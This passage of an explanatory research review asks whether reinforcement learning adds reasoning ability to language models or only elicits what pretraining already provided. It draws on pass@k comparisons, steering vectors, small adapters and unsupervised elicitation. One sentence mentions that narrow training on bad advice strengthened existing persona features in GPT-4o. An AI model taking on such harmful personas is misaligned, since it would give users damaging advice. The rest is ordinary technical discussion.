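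*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when allowed one try per problem, but the originals solved more problems when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 tries. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

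The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled the solutions it was most likely to write. They conclude that this kind of training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't extend it. The likelihood comparison covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

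Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A distilled model with 7 billion weights performed well above its base model no matter how many tries both had. The same test can therefore detect new ability, at least when that ability comes from a stronger model.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

A model given many tries can also get the right answer by guessing. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked answers at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries.

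Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. The base model solved 25 school maths problems in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The trained models did about as well on the same check. These numbers are small, but they show that most of the base model's rare successes weren't pure luck.

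They also tested programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, and found the same pattern. This answers the objection about guessing, but those comparisons started from models that had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, not from base models. The programming results are therefore weaker evidence of what next-token prediction alone provides.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replaced pass@*k* with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, which counts a try only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. On this measure, a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook a model from the same training project given enough tries, so much of the disagreement is about which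 successes to count. The stricter measure depends on an automatic verifier judging the reasoning correctly, and checking solutions by hand is practical for only a few dozen problems.

Another reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They report that it solved some problems that the starting model never solved, no matter how many tries it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. They thought current methods might explore too little, and suggested longer training and letting models interact with an environment over several turns.

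Their result is best read as a finding about modest training runs on small open models. Laboratories have since trained their leading models with far more reinforcement learning, and outside researchers cannot sample from most of the base models to repeat the comparison. For the models tested, the result is good evidence that prediction alone had already produced most of the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning made reliable.

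### Steering a base model to reason

If a base model already has the parts of reasoning, researchers might be able to switch them on without retraining it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its dictionary had only 5 to 15 entries, for operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Large dictionaries change a good deal between training runs, but in five runs with 15 entries, 93% of the entries matched.

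Next, they learned a steering vector in the base model for each operation. They didn't use the autoencoder's directions, because a direction that describes activations well may not change what a model does. They ran both models on the same text, found tokens where the models' predictions differed, and trained the vectors to move the base model towards the reasoning model's choice.

The combined system writes with the base model. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add. The researchers then measured how much of the difference in accuracy this closed:

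gap recovered = (steered − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

The table gives some of the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
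| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three sets of maths problems, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. It changed only 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement learning models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results, although the two teams used very different methods.

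The choice of operation mattered. Adding a randomly chosen vector from the set recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs tested, and adding meaningless directions made the base model worse. But a model that could already solve the problems ran alongside the base model throughout, indicating where it was going wrong and how to correct it. Knowing when to check a result may be a large part of being able to reason. If so, the second model supplied part of the ability that the experiment was meant to test for in the base model.

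The results behind the 76% average also varied with problem difficulty. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 90% of the gap on school maths but only 49% to 60% on the harder sets. The unrecovered part may be something new that the training added, or the vectors may have been too crude to capture it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the distilled models.

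### Training very few numbers

Retraining a very small part of a model avoids the need for a second model at the time of use. A rank-1 adapter leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two vectors to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *u* and *v* together contain 8,192. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which adapters like this recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance. They also cite a study in which reinforcement learning on one carefully chosen maths problem markedly improved a model's reasoning. One problem contains too little information to teach that much, so most of the skill must have been there already. Similarly, narrow training on bad advice strengthened persona features that GPT-4o already had.

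The idea goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2023. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable assistant. They suggested that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Critics objected that the hypothesis was too vague to test because nobody had defined "superficial".

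*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives it a measurable form. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that this program is far shorter if it can call on a pretrained model:

*C*(task, given the model) ≪ *C*(task)

Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to perform well at maths, translation and following instructions. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a four-kilobyte program is about four million times smaller.

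The study also found that pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it could still take megabytes or gigabytes of further information. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. Even if post-training adds little knowledge, it does more than the word "superficial" suggests, because it makes abilities much easier to reach.

A short program can still teach a new skill. Instructions for factoring a number by trying each possible divisor take up less than a kilobyte, and they would teach the method to any system that could divide but didn't know it. Success after a small amount of training is strong evidence of elicitation only when the skill, such as fluent translation between two languages, couldn't fit into so little information.

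### Elicitation without right answers

Any training on correct answers may teach the model what it is supposed to know already, so some researchers leave the answers out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes internal coherence maximization, a method in which a pretrained model creates its own training labels.

In one version of the method, the model labels a set of questions, and the program corrects labels that contradict one another. For instance, if two proposed solutions to a sum give different totals, they can't both be right. The program then splits the questions into groups. It trains the model on all but one group, has the model relabel the remaining group, and again removes contradictions. After doing this for each group, it trains the model on the new labels and repeats the process. A label is kept if the model can predict it from the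 others and it doesn't conflict with them.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched the accuracy of training on correct labels. These methods don't give the model any correct answers, so it is hard to explain the gain as teaching. The paper also notes that the whole process is only partly unsupervised, because the model had already learned from human text.

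Coherent labels can still be false. If a model's training text contained a consistent system of astrology, labels based on it might predict one another as well as labels based on astronomy. Krestnikov's small models likewise did not favor right solutions over wrong ones when the wrong ones all followed the same false rule. The method should therefore work best where the true answers fit together better than any set of mistakes, as they often do in mathematics.

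Another method changes only how the program samples from the base model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports that Karan and Du (2025) matched supervised training with Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The program writes an answer, proposes a change to part of it, and keeps the change with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model. This can favour answers that are likely as a whole.

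A low temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately, which can give a different result from sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions. For example, a solution might begin with "Suppose" (probability 0.6) or "Let" (0.4). "Suppose" leads to five equally likely solutions, each with a probability of 0.12, while "Let" leads to a single solution with a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the first words and picks "Suppose" 69% of the time. If it squares the probabilities of whole solutions instead, the "Let" solution gets 0.16 and the other five get 0.072 in total, so it picks "Let" 69% of the time. Both methods use the same weights, so any improvement must come from what the base model had already learned.

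### When elicitation fails

If a model fails a prompt 1,000 times in a row, its success rate on that prompt is unlikely to be above 0.3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 1,000 times in only about 5% of cases. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, a model could fail 1,000 times even when its activations ranked the right answer first. The estimate also applies only to the prompt tested. In Calderon and colleagues' study, prompting with the original passage often brought out facts that a plain question didn't.

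The answer format can also make a model look worse at a task than it is. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, Qwen3 8B scored 84.8% when it could answer freely, below the 93.2% of a model half its size. Of its 1,200 answers, 113 contained neither "YES" nor "NO". When the researchers used its logits with one fitted threshold instead of its written answers, its accuracy rose to 94.2%.

A model is more likely to lack a piece of knowledge if several different methods fail to find it on the same task. Villuri and colleagues gave models a list of moves across a grid and asked whether an ant would end up at a certain point. On long paths, the logit margin ranked a true endpoint above a false one 54% of the time and the probe 58%, where guessing would give 50%. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe reached 70%. Because the probe could detect the answer when the model had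 partly worked it out, its failure on long paths is stronger evidence that the answer was absent. Even so, a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, and the model might have followed the long paths if it could have written down each step.

For facts, it would also help to know what was in the model's training text. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of models' knowledge, whether they use answers or activations, for rarely checking this. If a fact appears nowhere in that text, failure to elicit it is unsurprising, and a right answer may be an inference or a guess. If it appears hundreds of times and every method fails, either the methods or the training could be at fault. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding invented facts to a model's training text a known number of times and checking which methods elicit them.
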